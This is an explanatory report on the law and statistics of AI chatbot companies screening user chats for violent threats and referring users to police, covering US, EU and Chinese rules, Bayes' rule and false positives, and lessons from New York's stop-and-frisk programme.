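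Most of the lawyers who have written on whether a chat with an AI is a communication think it is. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, points out that for over 20 years courts have treated the traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communication, although only a computer answers. She quotes the surveillance law specialists Stephanie Pell and Richard Salgado, who argue that a prompt counts as content "even if there is no second party or communicant".

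Federal investigators seem to agree. In 2025, an agent looking for a suspect known only by his username and ChatGPT prompts cited the Act when applying for a warrant to OpenAI. Pfefferkorn treats this as a concession that the Act applies, but she admits that the agent may have copied a template he used for email.

Her comparison with websites has a weakness. In 2005, a federal court in New York decided that the airline JetBlue did not provide an electronic communication service just because customers could book flights on its website. JetBlue was a party to those communications and didn't carry messages for other people. A chatbot company could make the same argument. It could also argue that it is the intended recipient of every prompt, and that the Act permits disclosure with the recipient's consent. Martin's best reply is probably that the company stores his past conversations for him,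 as an email provider would.

Under the California Court of Appeal's *Snap, Inc. v. The Superior Court of San Diego County* (2024), a company also falls outside the Act if it can access and use customers' data for its own business purposes. A man charged with murdering his brother sought the brother's messages from Snapchat, Facebook and Instagram, hoping to show that his brother had been violent. Snap and Meta argued unsuccessfully that the Act barred them from handing the messages over. Many chatbot companies train their models on users' conversations, so the same reasoning could easily apply to them.

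That ruling is an uncertain guide. GMSR's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*, a law firm's page on the case, records that California's highest court agreed to review it in September 2024 and had all the briefs by January 2025. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that lawyers on a 2026 panel thought the Act probably covered many chatbots, but conceded that its outdated definitions could lead a court to decide otherwise.

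If chatbots fall outside the Act, a company would no longer need an emergency, consent or any other exception before it volunteered a chat to the police. It would be bound only by its own promises and any applicable state privacy law. Users whose messages worry a reviewer but don't suggest any danger to life would lose the most, because an emergency referral is lawful whether or not the Act covers chatbots.

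### What doctors and therapists may disclose

People often compare chatbots to therapists, whom US law allows to break a confidence in some circumstances. The federal rule is section 164.512(j) of the privacy regulations under HIPAA, the health information law. California's rule for psychotherapists is section 56.10(c)(19) of its Civil Code. Neither ordinarily covers a general-purpose chatbot, but Cheon and colleagues use both, together with the emergency exception, as benchmarks for referral.

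| | Stored Communications Act, emergencies | HIPAA | California psychotherapists |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Danger** | Death or serious physical injury | Serious threat to health or safety | Serious threat to health or safety |
| **Timing** | An emergency that requires disclosure without delay | Imminent | Imminent |
| **Who is at risk** | Any person | A person or the public | A reasonably foreseeable victim |
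| **Recipient** | A government body | Someone reasonably able to prevent or lessen the threat, including its target | Someone reasonably able to prevent or lessen the threat, including its target |

All three require a good-faith belief, and none sets a probability threshold. HIPAA presumes good faith if the belief rests on actual knowledge or on a credible account from someone who appears to know the facts. The medical rules also require that disclosure be necessary to prevent or lessen the threat, so the therapist must consider whether telling someone would help.

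A therapist who feared for the supervisor could telephone him, but the emergency exception lets a chatbot company tell only a government body, as the last row of the table shows. The company would need another exception before it could warn the supervisor about what Martin wrote. OpenAI's notices to trusted contacts avoid this difficulty because the user has named the contact in advance. The Act therefore makes it easier for a company to tell the police than to warn the victim, even where a warning might do more good.

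HIPAA lets a doctor help the police identify a patient who admits taking part in a violent crime, unless the patient admitted it in therapy meant to curb that behaviour. Someone who asks a chatbot for the same kind of help has no such protection.

In practice, the same good-faith standard also protects Martin less when a reviewer applies it than when a therapist does. The therapist may have known him for months, can ask him what he meant, and can see whether he is laughing, while the reviewer has only the text. Cheon and colleagues partly make up for this by calling for human review and advance disclosure of the facts that decide a referral, which none of the three laws requires. They would also let a company refer a user when the timing of an attack is unclear, if he has made concrete preparations and a person has confirmed that he intends to attack and realistically could.

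### Suspicion in Europe, illegal activity in China

Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires a report where US law only permits one. A hosting service must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities when it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety, and must give them all the relevant information it has. This duty applies whether the crime has already happened, is under way, or is likely to happen.

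"Suspicion" is a lower threshold than a belief that there is an emergency, and the article does not require the danger to be imminent. A reviewer in Europe who had read Martin's messages about his supervisor, the rifle and the late shift would struggle to argue that they raised no suspicion. But the duty applies only once a company becomes aware of the information, and Article 8 rules out any general obligation to monitor what users store. It is debatable whether a flag that nobody has opened makes a company "aware".

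It is also unclear whether Article 18 applies to chatbots. The Act defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. Saved prompts and uploaded files fit that description fairly well, but the chatbot's replies don't, because the company's model writes them. The company could also argue that storage is only a minor part of a service that generates text. Still, it probably counts as hosting the saved prompts, since Martin can come back a week later and find them. Treating ChatGPT's search function as a search engine wouldn't settle the question, because Article 18 applies only to hosting services.

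China's rules are broader and explicitly cover chatbots. Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a provider that discovers a user engaging in illegal activity must act against the user, for example by warning, restricting or banning them. It must also keep the records and report to the relevant authorities. The duty applies even without a threat to life, an emergency or an identifiable victim, so it can cover political speech that Chinese law forbids.

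Article 11 of the same measures requires providers to protect what users type and not to pass it on illegally, but a report required by Article 14 is legal. The reporting duty depends on what a company "discovers", but trying to avoid it by not looking would be risky, because Article 9 also makes providers responsible for the content their services produce.

### Would the police need a warrant?

The US Constitution may protect Martin's chats even if the Stored Communications Act doesn't. The Fourth Amendment generally requires police to get a warrant before searching something in which a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy. But under the doctrine Tokson objected to, information voluntarily given to a company loses this protection. As of May 2026, federal courts appeared not to have decided whether the doctrine applied to chatbot histories, according to the Congressional Research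 Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026).

Email is the closest precedent. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the government needed a warrant to obtain a businessman's emails from his internet provider, even though the provider could read them. The court warned, however, that if a provider says it intends to "audit, inspect, and monitor" its customers' messages, that might be enough to make an expectation of privacy unreasonable. This warning matters more for chatbots than it did for email, because chatbot companies now announce something very similar. A court that took it literally would give users less protection the more openly a company described its reviews, perversely rewarding companies for being vague.

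The Supreme Court has since given users more protection. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it required a warrant for 127 days of records showing where a man's phone had been. De Mello Barreto takes the factors that courts have drawn from that ruling and applies them to chatbots. Conversations with chatbots are at least as revealing as movements, and hundreds of millions of people have them. The comparison's weakest point is that a phone records its location automatically, while a user decides what to type.

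That weakness shrank in June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Okello Chatrie, a bank robber, had turned on Google's Location History, and the government argued that he had therefore chosen to share his movements. Six justices rejected this argument, comparing the records to emails and documents that a user reasonably regards as his own even when they are stored on Google's servers. *Supreme Court rules constitutional privacy protections apply to cellphone users location history* (Sherman, 2026) reports that Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that Chatrie had handed over the information voluntarily. The Court did not decide whether the warrant in the case was valid.

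*Chatrie* is a ruling about location, and Best Lawyers cautions that it doesn't by itself establish a constitutional interest in the content of a prompt. But *Chatrie* and *Warshak* together strongly support the argument that a detective needs a warrant to demand Martin's chats.

### When the company has already looked

None of this stops the company from volunteering the chats. If a private party searches something on its own initiative and tells the police what it found, the police may generally look at the same thing without a warrant. In the leading case, *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), delivery workers opened a damaged parcel and found white powder. A federal agent could examine it again because he learned nothing about the contents that the workers hadn't already found. Their discovery would not have allowed him to open a second parcel without a warrant.

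Sullivan's point about images reported by Google's software comes from *United States v. Wilson* (2021). Luke Wilson attached four images to an email. The software matched them to images that Google's staff had earlier identified as child sexual abuse material, and Google reported them without anyone opening Wilson's files. An investigator then opened all four without a warrant. A federal appeals court in California ruled that the investigator's search went further than Google's because he viewed files that no Google employee had opened.

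Other courts disagree about such matches. Two federal appeals courts had already allowed investigators to open matched files, and a California state court had upheld the search of these same four images. Their reasoning is strongest for an exact copy, since anyone who has seen the original knows what the copy shows. It doesn't apply to a classifier that marks Martin's messages as probably threatening, because nobody has read those messages and the label may be wrong.

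If a company sends flagged chats to the police without human review, officers might need a warrant to read them. Human review guards against false positives, but it also means that officers can usually read the messages the reviewer has read without a warrant. If she has read three messages and the company sends a user's whole history, an officer may need a warrant to read the rest. Officers can act without a warrant in a real emergency, so these limits matter mainly after the danger has passed.

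### Why Congress can't simply order companies to search

The private-search rule may no longer apply if the government compels a company to search or encourages it strongly enough. The company may then become an agent of the state, and the Fourth Amendment would govern what its software and reviewers do. Scanning everyone's chats would be hard to defend under that standard, since the company has no evidence against most of the people it scans. A court could exclude what the search found, and some dangerous users might avoid conviction because the law required the scan.

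A company's search can count as a government search even if the law encourages it without requiring it. The federal rules in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) required railways to test crews for drugs after serious accidents and authorised tests in some other situations. The Supreme Court treated even the optional tests as government searches, because the rules removed legal barriers to testing and made plain that the government wanted the tests done and wanted to share the results. The Court still upheld the tests as reasonable for railway safety, so a search with the state behind it isn't necessarily unlawful.

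In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), an appeals court rejected Carsten Rosenow's argument that federal law had turned Yahoo into an arm of the government. Yahoo had investigated accounts connected with the sale of child sexual abuse in the Philippines, and its reports helped lead the FBI to him. In a passage that de Mello Barreto quotes, the court explained that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching", because companies must report the abuse material they find but remain free not to search for it. The court also accepted that companies had their own reasons for wanting such material off their services.

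Congress could probably write a similar rule for threats, requiring companies to report any they happen to find. But De Mello Barreto points out that such a duty gives companies a reason to stop looking. Informal requests also carry risks, because if a detective asks a company to watch Martin's account and it does, a court may treat the company's next reading of his chats as a police search.

### The choice that remains

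US law leaves the threshold for acting on violent threats almost entirely to the company. Federal law doesn't require it to scan chats, read the ones its software flags, or report a user who appears to be planning a murder. Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, want Congress to state more clearly that key disclosure exceptions are optional. California requires psychotherapists to protect a patient's identifiable victim under a rule that grew out of the *Tarasoff* case, but that duty doesn't automatically extend to a software company.

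One company could report Martin on Saturday evening because of the rifle and the question about the late shift. Another could wait until he wrote that he was going to the warehouse, and a third could do nothing even then. All three would comply with federal law, as long as the first honestly believed there was an emergency, although a victim's family might sue the third under state law. OpenAI could therefore loosen its criteria without a change in the statute or anyone's permission.

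The law also treats each referral separately. If a reviewer believed in good faith a hundred times that someone was about to die, and was wrong ninety-nine times, all hundred referrals could still be lawful. The emergency exception does not require the company to count its mistakes.

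## How does the rarity of real attacks change what a flag proves?

If attackers are rare enough, even an honest and careful reviewer can be wrong about 99 of every 100 people she flags. Software has the same problem on a larger scale. Nearly everyone it scans is harmless, so even if it wrongly flags only a tiny fraction of them, they can far outnumber the real attackers it catches.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless users whom the software flags, while precision is the share of flagged users who are really dangerous. A company can have a very low false-positive rate and still have very low precision, because precision depends largely on the base rate, meaning how common real cases are among everyone it screens.

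### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, named after an eighteenth-century English clergyman, connects these figures. It is simplest in terms of odds, the number of dangerous users for each harmless one. Start with the odds before the flag and multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the software flags a dangerous user than a harmless one:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

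*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies the rule to the risk-assessment tools that US courts use on more than a million defendants a year. Suppose 100 of 10,000 defendants would be violent if released before trial, so the odds are 1 to 99. A tool that flags 90 of those 100, and only 90 of the other 9,900, has a likelihood ratio of 99, yet only half of its flags are right. Pollanen estimates that the tools in use reach ratios of about 2 to 6. In most places, between 2 and 5 percent of released defendants are rearrested for a violent felony. At a rate of 3 percent, about 16 percent of the flags from a tool with a ratio of 6 would be right.

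Adjusting the software's scores doesn't make it any better at telling attackers from hunters. A company could rescale the scores until 80 percent of users with a score of 0.8 really were dangerous, which would make the scores more accurate as probabilities. But Pollanen proves that if the adjustment keeps users in the same order, the likelihood ratio at each cut-off stays the same.

It is a common mistake to infer that a flag is reliable because the false-positive rate is tiny. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) identifies this as the prosecutor's fallacy and explains why DNA evidence can avoid it. Suppose a DNA profile would match one innocent person in a billion, and the police search a database of a million people. They should expect 0.001 false matches, so a match is strong evidence. But software that wrongly flags one harmless user in a thousand produces 1.2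 million false flags when it scans 1.2 billion of them.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is even less informative. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested two AI models on 385 computer logs, four of which showed an employee misusing access. A program that never raised an alarm would have been 99 percent accurate. The average precision was about 9 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 2 percent for GPT-4o, both of which are now old models.

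### An invented company with 1,000 attackers

In this example, an AI company has 1.2 billion users, as many as ChatGPT. All the other figures are invented. Of those users, 1,000 are planning an attack. The company's software catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. Staff read every flagged chat and pass on 80 percent of the real attackers and 1 percent of the harmless users. Investigators then examine the remaining accounts in depth and keep 80 percent of the real attackers and 2 percent of the harmless users.

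| Stage | Attackers remaining | Harmless users remaining | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | about 1.2 billion | 0.00008% |
| After the automated flag | 900 | about 1.2 million | 0.075% |
| After the first human review | 720 | about 12,000 | 5.7% |
| After the in-depth investigation | 576 | about 240 | 71% |

If the company knew only that the software had flagged Martin, the chance that he was planning an attack would be about one in 1,300. Sending officers to his home on that basis would be indefensible. Yet the flag is the strongest of the three pieces of evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 900, compared with 80 for the first reviewers' judgment and 40 for the investigators'. Multiplying the initial odds of one to 1.2 million by all three ratios gives odds of 2.4 to one that he was planning an attack.

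The company still misses 424 attackers. The software never flags 100 of them, the first reviewers dismiss 180, and the investigators dismiss 144. If staff read only flagged chats, they cannot catch the 100 that the software missed. OpenAI handles suspected child abuse this way, writing in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) that review by its human experts "occurs only when a classifier flags potential abuse".

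### When everyone reads the same text

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the errors at each stage are independent. The example assumes that investigators dismiss 98 percent of the harmless users who reach them, even though these users have already convinced one reviewer. But those 12,000 people got through because their messages look like real plans, so they may convince the investigators too. Some may be novelists who never step out of character, and others may be angry men who describe in detail a murder they will never attempt.

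Suppose that 3,000 of the 12,000 harmless people wrote messages that no reader could tell from a real plan. The investigators would pass on all 3,000, plus 2 percent of the other 9,000. The police would then hear about 576 attackers and 3,180 harmless people, so precision would be 15 percent instead of 71 percent. If a third reader of the same text also dismissed a fifth of the attackers, she would miss 115 of them and remove hardly any of the harmless people, and precision would fall to 13 percent.

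An investigator therefore learns much more by looking through the account's history than by only rereading the flagged messages. She may find, for example, that the murder in those messages is part of a novel the user is writing.

Two readers of the same text can still correct each other if they tend to make different mistakes. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) tested software that looks for signs of psychological risk in AI conversations, such as a chatbot claiming to have a body. Two simple classifiers had a precision of 65.6 and 67.9 percent, and a language model acting as judge had 88.4 percent. When the language model had to confirm a classifier's flags, precision rose to 96.6 percent. Companies could probably get a similar gain when screening for violent language. But although a human checker can see from the text whether a chatbot claimed to have a body, she can't see from it whether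 Martin will go to the warehouse.

### What a mistake costs

A probability doesn't decide anything until the company also considers what its mistakes cost. Call the probability that a user is an attacker *p*. Let *C* be the cost of acting against a harmless user, and *L* the loss the company avoids by acting against a real attacker. If the company acts, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If it does nothing, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. It should act when the expected loss is larger, and rearranging the two terms gives the threshold:

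*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose that needlessly reading a private chat does 1 unit of harm, a wrong referral does 1,000, and acting in time against an attacker prevents 2,000. Reading is then worthwhile when *p* is above 1/2,001, or about 0.05 percent, and referral is worthwhile when *p* is above 1/3, or about 33 percent. At these thresholds, the company accepts up to 2,000 needless readings, or two wrong referrals, for each attacker it finds.

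This test allows the invented company to read its flagged chats, since 0.075 percent of the users are attackers. It does not allow the company to call the police after the first review, when the figure is 5.7 percent, but it does after the investigation, when the figure is 71 percent. The next table shows that this result is fragile.

| Change to the example | Real after the first review | Real after the investigation | Above 33%? |
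|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7% | 71% | Yes |
| 100 attackers among the users | 0.6% | 19% | No |
| 10,000 attackers among the users | 37.5% | 96% | Yes, even before the investigation |
| Software wrongly flags 1% of harmless users | 0.6% | 19% | No |
| 3,000 harmless users whom no reader can tell from attackers | 5.7% | 15% | No |

Nobody knows how many of ChatGPT's users are planning an attack, or therefore which of the first three rows is closest to the truth. The value of *L* matters as much. If it is 20,000, the threshold for referral falls to 4.8 percent, and the company could call the police after the first review. At 200, the threshold rises to 83 percent, which even the investigators' cases would not reach.

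The formula also sets the threshold for reading too low if the company counts the full value of *L* at every step, because reading a chat doesn't by itself stop an attack. In the example, staff eventually report only 64 percent of the attackers whose chats they read, so finding one among the flagged chats prevents 1,280 units of harm on average, not 2,000. That raises the threshold for reading to 0.078 percent, just above the 0.075 percent of flagged chats that come from attackers. The totals fall short by a wider margin. About 1.2 million needless readings do 1.2 million units of harm and 240 wrong referrals do another 240,000, while reporting 576 attackers prevents 1,152,000. By the company's own figures, the process does more harm than good, although each step seemed to pass its test.

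A rule can also be too loose even when its average precision is high. Suppose the first reviewers become more cautious and pass on 90 percent of the attackers and 2 percent of the harmless users. The company then reports 648 attackers and 480 harmless people, so its precision is 57 percent, which is still above the threshold. But the change added 72 attackers and 240 harmless people, so only 23 percent of the *extra* referrals are attackers, which is below the threshold. To learn whether its rule is too loose, a company should look at the weakest cases it reports.

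### Can anyone put a price on a police visit?

Many people will object that these harms have no common unit. A dead supervisor and a family frightened by officers at the door are different kinds of harm, and it seems absurd to call one exactly half as bad as the other. A moral version of the objection is that, even if someone could measure both harms, the hunter never agreed to give up his evening or his liberty for a stranger's safety.

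The reply to the first point is that every threshold implies a ratio, even if nobody writes it down. A company that calls the police whenever an attack seems more likely than not treats a wrong referral as being as bad as a missed attacker. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. His ratio gives a threshold of 91 percent in the formula, close to the 90 percent that US judges gave on average for proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Writing down the ratio lets outsiders argue with it, though it doesn't make the ratio correct. They might ask whether the company has counted the harm to the user or only its own legal bills and bad publicity.

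The moral version is harder to answer, because with a large enough *L* the formula would justify a police visit on almost no evidence. At *L* = 1,000,000, it would let the company report a user who had one chance in a thousand of being dangerous. Anyone who thinks people have a right not to face the police on such weak evidence needs a minimum probability that applies however large *L* is, and the formula can't supply one. US law doesn't offer an obvious figure either. Pollanen cites work by the legal scholar Sandra Mayson, who found no agreement on how probable a future crime must be to justify detaining a defendant before trial.

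### What OpenAI measured for abuse images

Companies have published better evidence about software that looks for child sexual abuse images. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for such images, free to vetted organisations. *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, in the company's own evaluation, the classifier would flag 48 percent fewer user-uploaded images than OpenAI's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Its flags were therefore about twice as likely to be right. Because the evaluation compares the two tools only with each other, the share of flags that were right could have risen from 10 to 20 percent or from 40 to 80.

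With an improvement of that size, the invented company's software would prevent more harm than it caused. If it raised 48 percent fewer flags and still caught 900 attackers, staff would read about 624,000 chats needlessly and wrongly report about 125 people. The total harm would fall to roughly 750,000 units, well below the 1,152,000 units prevented.

Three early partners also tested OpenAI's classifier, but their results measure different things. At fal, a company that hosts AI models, reviewers confirmed 72 percent of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. This measures precision only for those flags. At invideo AI, which makes video software, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. Precision there may have been higher or lower, since a ban depends on the company's rules as well as on the image. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90 percent of cases involving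 drawings or animations that sexualise children, which shows how many such cases it missed but not how many of its flags were false alarms.

OpenAI (2026) also published a model card, a document that describes how a model was built and tested. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), the card explains why a classifier's precision in real traffic can be very different from its precision on a held-out test set. ROOST makes safety tools and worked with OpenAI on the release, so it isn't a neutral observer, but the point follows from Bayes' rule. Test sets usually contain a much larger share of real cases than ordinary traffic does. The same classifier's precision would also differ between a site where abuse images are common and one where they are rare.

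An overall error rate can also hide large differences between groups. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out that the classifier caught about 61.3 percent of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups. They can't say whether rival classifiers do better, because their makers don't publish these figures. They also note that researchers have found demographic disparities in text moderation for years, so a company that screens chats for threats should check for them too.

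Pollanen describes a related problem with tools that count warning signs. In heavily policed neighbourhoods, harmless people have more arrests on record, so the tools flag more of them and precision drops, even if violence is no more common there. Chatbots may have a similar problem. Someone who writes to ChatGPT every night will produce more alarming sentences over a year than someone who asks it for recipes once a month. If software adds up those sentences without adjusting for how much each person writes, it will raise more false alarms about the people who confide in the chatbot most.

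### Nobody has published the figures for threats

As of early December 2026, no AI company appears to have published an error rate for the software that screens chats for violence against others. Christakis (2026), cited by Cheon and colleagues, found that the criteria for reports to the police, the number of reports and their error rates were largely undisclosed. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) argues that the public should know the false-positive rates of automated screening systems, because even very accurate ones produce many false alarms when they screen whole populations. The same argument applies to software that screens users' chats with AI.

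Tests on related tasks suggest that the invented 0.1 percent false alarm rate may be optimistic. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) describes a detector for users who try to manipulate a chatbot over several messages. It caught 534 of 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations, or 1.2 percent. Role play and creative writing set off many of the false alarms, and they would cause false alarms in a threat detector too. If the invented company's software made mistakes at this rate, staff would have to read about 14.4 million flagged chats, and only 17 percent of the final referrals would be real.

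In the test, about one conversation in 18 was an attack, and 81.5 percent of the detector's flags were correct. With the same error rates and one attacker among 1.2 million users, only about one flag in 16,000 would be correct.

*AICompanionBench* (2026) comes closer to the subject, because its categories include physical and verbal aggression. It tested 20 AI models on excerpts from conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot. Many had low precision on aggression, and some mistook a harmless role play for physical violence. Mistral Medium 3 did worst, labelling 417 of 465 safe conversations as harmful. That model is unsuitable for screening users, and newer ones may well recognise role play better. Even then, the benchmark tests only how well they recognise harmful text.

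Missed attackers are even harder to count than false alarms. A company could have people read a random sample of chats, whether or not the software had flagged them. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), clinicians read 600 random conversations with a mental health chatbot without knowing how the software had rated them. The study used the rule of thumb that if readers find no missed cases among *n* conversations, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. For 600 conversations, that limit is 0.5 percent, which is useful when suicidal thoughts are fairly common among users.

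Random sampling is an impractical way to measure how many attackers the software misses. In the invented example, the software misses 100 attackers among 1.2 billion users, or one in 12 million. To show that the rate was no higher than that, staff would have to read the chats of 36 million randomly chosen users without finding a missed attacker, and nearly all of those users would have given the company no reason to look. A smaller sample of chats that scored just below the software's cut-off would be more likely to turn up missed attackers and would expose far fewer people, but it still wouldn't find an attacker who wrote nothing alarming.

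## What did low thresholds produce in police stops and school monitoring?

Police stops and school monitoring are older than chatbot screening, and their mistakes are better documented than those in the records AI companies publish. New York's police had to fill in a form after every street stop, and US schools use software to scan what pupils write, much as chatbot companies do. In both cases, officials often acted on weak suspicion, and some of the results are public.

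### New York's 4.4 million stops

Between January 2004 and June 2012, New York police officers stopped people 4.4 million times. They frisked the person in 52 percent of the stops and found a weapon in 1.5 percent of those frisks. Six percent of the stops led to an arrest, another 6 percent to a summons, and the other 88 percent to no further action. In *Floyd et al v. The City of New York et al*, the federal judge Scheindlin (2013) set out these undisputed figures and ruled that the city had violated people's constitutional rights by stopping them without enough suspicion and by targeting black and Hispanic people.

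| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the city's residents in 2010 | 23% | 29% | 33% |
| Share of stops | 52% | 31% | 10% |
| Stops in which the officer recorded using force | 23% | 24% | 17% |
| Stops that found a weapon | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Stops that found other contraband | 1.8% | 1.7% | 2.3% |

Only 12 percent of these stops led to an arrest or a summons, which is below the averages of 30 and 42 percent that judges in the two surveys gave for reasonable suspicion. The other 88 percent of stops were not necessarily unlawful, because reasonable suspicion allows an officer to be wrong.

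New York's official threshold for police stops was never low. Officers needed reasonable suspicion, as the law requires, but the form they filled out let them tick boxes instead of explaining their reasons. They ticked "high crime area" on about 55 percent of forms and "furtive movements" on about 42 percent. One officer testified that a furtive movement could include changing direction, fidgeting, looking over one's shoulder or stuttering. Officers failed to name a specific suspected crime in 1 percent of stops in 2004 and 36 percent in 2009.

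Commanders also pressed officers to make more stops, and supervisors checked how many each officer made but not whether the facts justified them. The analysis of the forms found at least 200,000 stops without reasonable suspicion. Scheindlin thought the real number was probably far higher, partly because the plaintiffs' expert had not counted a stop as unjustified if the officer ticked both "furtive movements" and "high crime area". A chatbot company could make the same mistake by letting reviewers tick "violent tone" and "mentions a weapon" without writing down why they think a user is dangerous.

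### How strong was the suspicion behind each stop?

An average can hide a mix of well-founded stops and nearly random ones. In *Precinct or Prejudice*, Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) separated the two by studying about 760,000 stops from 2008 to 2012 in which the officer suspected someone of illegally carrying a weapon. They chose these stops because it is easy to check whether the person had a weapon.

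Researchers used about 300,000 police stops from 2009 and 2010 to build a statistical model that estimated the chance of finding a weapon. The model used only what an officer could have known beforehand, such as the place, the time, the person's apparent age and build, and the reasons ticked on the form. They then tested it on 288,158 stops from the next two years, and its estimates closely matched how often officers found weapons.

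Officers found a weapon in about 3 percent of the later stops. In 43 percent of these stops, the estimated chance of finding one had been below 1 percent. The 6 percent of stops with the highest estimates produced half of the weapons, which implies that officers found a weapon in about one in four of them. The 42 percent with the lowest estimates produced only a tenth of the weapons, which implies a rate of about one in 140.

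A simple points system did almost as well as the full model. It gave three points for a suspicious object, one for a suspicious bulge and one for the sights or sounds of criminal activity, and set a different threshold for each area. Police using it could have found half the weapons with 8 percent of the stops. "Furtive movements" earned no points because they didn't help predict a weapon.

The model ranks people whom officers had already decided to stop, so it can't pick suspects out of a crowd. It also can't account for anything officers noticed but didn't record. Most of the weapons were knives, but Goel and colleagues got a similar result for guns. Police could have found most of the guns with 12 percent of the stops.

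The city soon became a rough test of making fewer stops. After the court rulings and the election of a mayor who opposed the practice, officers made 3,985 weapon stops in the last four months of 2013, down from 33,683 in the same months of 2012. The share of stops that found a weapon (the hit rate) rose from 3 to 11 percent, which works out to roughly 440 weapons instead of about 1,000. Police made 88 percent fewer stops but also found fewer than half as many weapons. Goel and colleagues would have expected a hit rate of 17 percent, or nearly 700 weapons, if police had made only the stops that the model ranked highest.

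### What hit rates can and can't show about bias

Hit rates are also a common test for racial bias. The reasoning is that officers who require equally strong evidence for every stop should succeed about equally often with every group, so a lower hit rate for one group suggests that officers stop its members on weaker evidence. *No Runs, Few Hits, and Many Errors* applies this test to New York's stops and adds that an officer who only wanted to find more contraband would stop fewer people in the group with the lower rate.

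In the weapon stops, the hit rate was 2.5 percent for black people, 3.6 percent for Hispanic people and 11 percent for white people. But comparing hit rates to test for bias has a well-known weakness, because hit rates describe the average stop, while bias concerns the weakest evidence an officer will act on. Suppose an officer stops anyone with at least a 5 percent chance of carrying a weapon. In one group, everyone he stops has a 5 percent chance. In the other, half have a 5 percent chance and half have a 45 percent chance. His hit rates will be 5 and 25 percent, although he applied the same threshold to both groups. A biased officer could also end up with equal hit rates.

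Part of the gap in New York came from where the police made their stops. Officers acted on weaker evidence in high-crime areas, especially public housing, where many residents are black or Hispanic. Across the city, the hit rate for white people was 4.5 times the rate for black people, but within the same area it was on average twice as high. Goel and colleagues used their model to estimate what the hit rate would have been if the black people stopped had been white and everything else had stayed the same. It rose from 2.5 to 3.8 percent. They treat that difference as evidence of discrimination, an inference that depends on the model including everything else that mattered.

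*An Economic Analysis of Black-White Disparities in NYPD's Stop and Frisk Program* (Coviello and Persico, 2013) studied the same programme and reached the opposite conclusion. It found no bias against black people relative to white people, because officers were stopping white people even though those stops were less productive. Such results can depend on what counts as a hit. Goel and colleagues counted weapons instead of arrests because officers have more discretion over arrests, so a high arrest rate for one group might mean only that officers arrest that group too readily.

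One way around this weakness is to compare both how often police search each group and how often those searches find something. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2017) did this with data on more than 60 million state patrol stops and found evidence that officers searched black and Hispanic drivers on weaker grounds than they did white drivers. A chatbot company checking whether it treats speakers of different languages equally would face the same problem.

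### Did the stops prevent crime?

Supporters of the stops can reasonably reply to all these figures that a low hit rate could even be a sign of success. People who expect the police to stop them may leave their weapons at home, so a stop can prevent crime without finding anything.

The best summary of the evidence, *Police stops to reduce crime* (Petersen, Weisburd and colleagues, 2023), partly supports them. Across the 40 studies it reviewed, crime was 13 percent lower in areas where police used stops than in comparison areas. Crime also fell in neighbouring areas, so the stops didn't seem to be just moving it elsewhere. The criminologist Ratcliffe, in *Apples, Oranges and Aircraft Carriers*, comments that such a result would "normally be cause for celebration", because few police methods reduce crime much.

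But the review also found that people the police had stopped were worse off than people in comparison groups. Their odds of a mental health problem were 46 percent higher, and their odds of a physical health problem were 36 percent higher. They also had worse opinions of the police and reported committing more offences. The link with mental health was stronger for young people. Only one of the 40 studies was a randomised trial, and many of the studies of individuals couldn't show whether the problems began before or after the stop. Petersen and colleagues still found it hard to recommend stops over other ways of policing high-crime places, which have better evidence and often avoid these harms.

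Results from New York itself are weaker. *Do stop question and frisk practices deter crime* found a "significant yet modest" effect on the street segments where police made stops. The University of Pennsylvania's *Does Stop-And-Frisk Reduce Crime?* puts that effect at around 2 percent. *The Impact of Police Stops on Precinct Robbery and Burglary Rates* looked at whole precincts from 2003 to 2010 and found few effects.

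Many such studies can't separate the effect of the stops from that of the extra officers who made them. In *The Effects of Local Police Surges on Crime and Arrests*, MacDonald, Fagan and Geller (2016) tried to separate the two by comparing zones where New York sent large numbers of new officers with other parts of the same precincts, before and after the officers arrived. Reported crime fell by about 12 percent in the zones. Stops based on signs of an actual crime, such as a drug deal or someone casing a building, were linked to part of that fall. Stops based only on general suspicion, including furtive movements, increased the most and had no measurable effect on crime.

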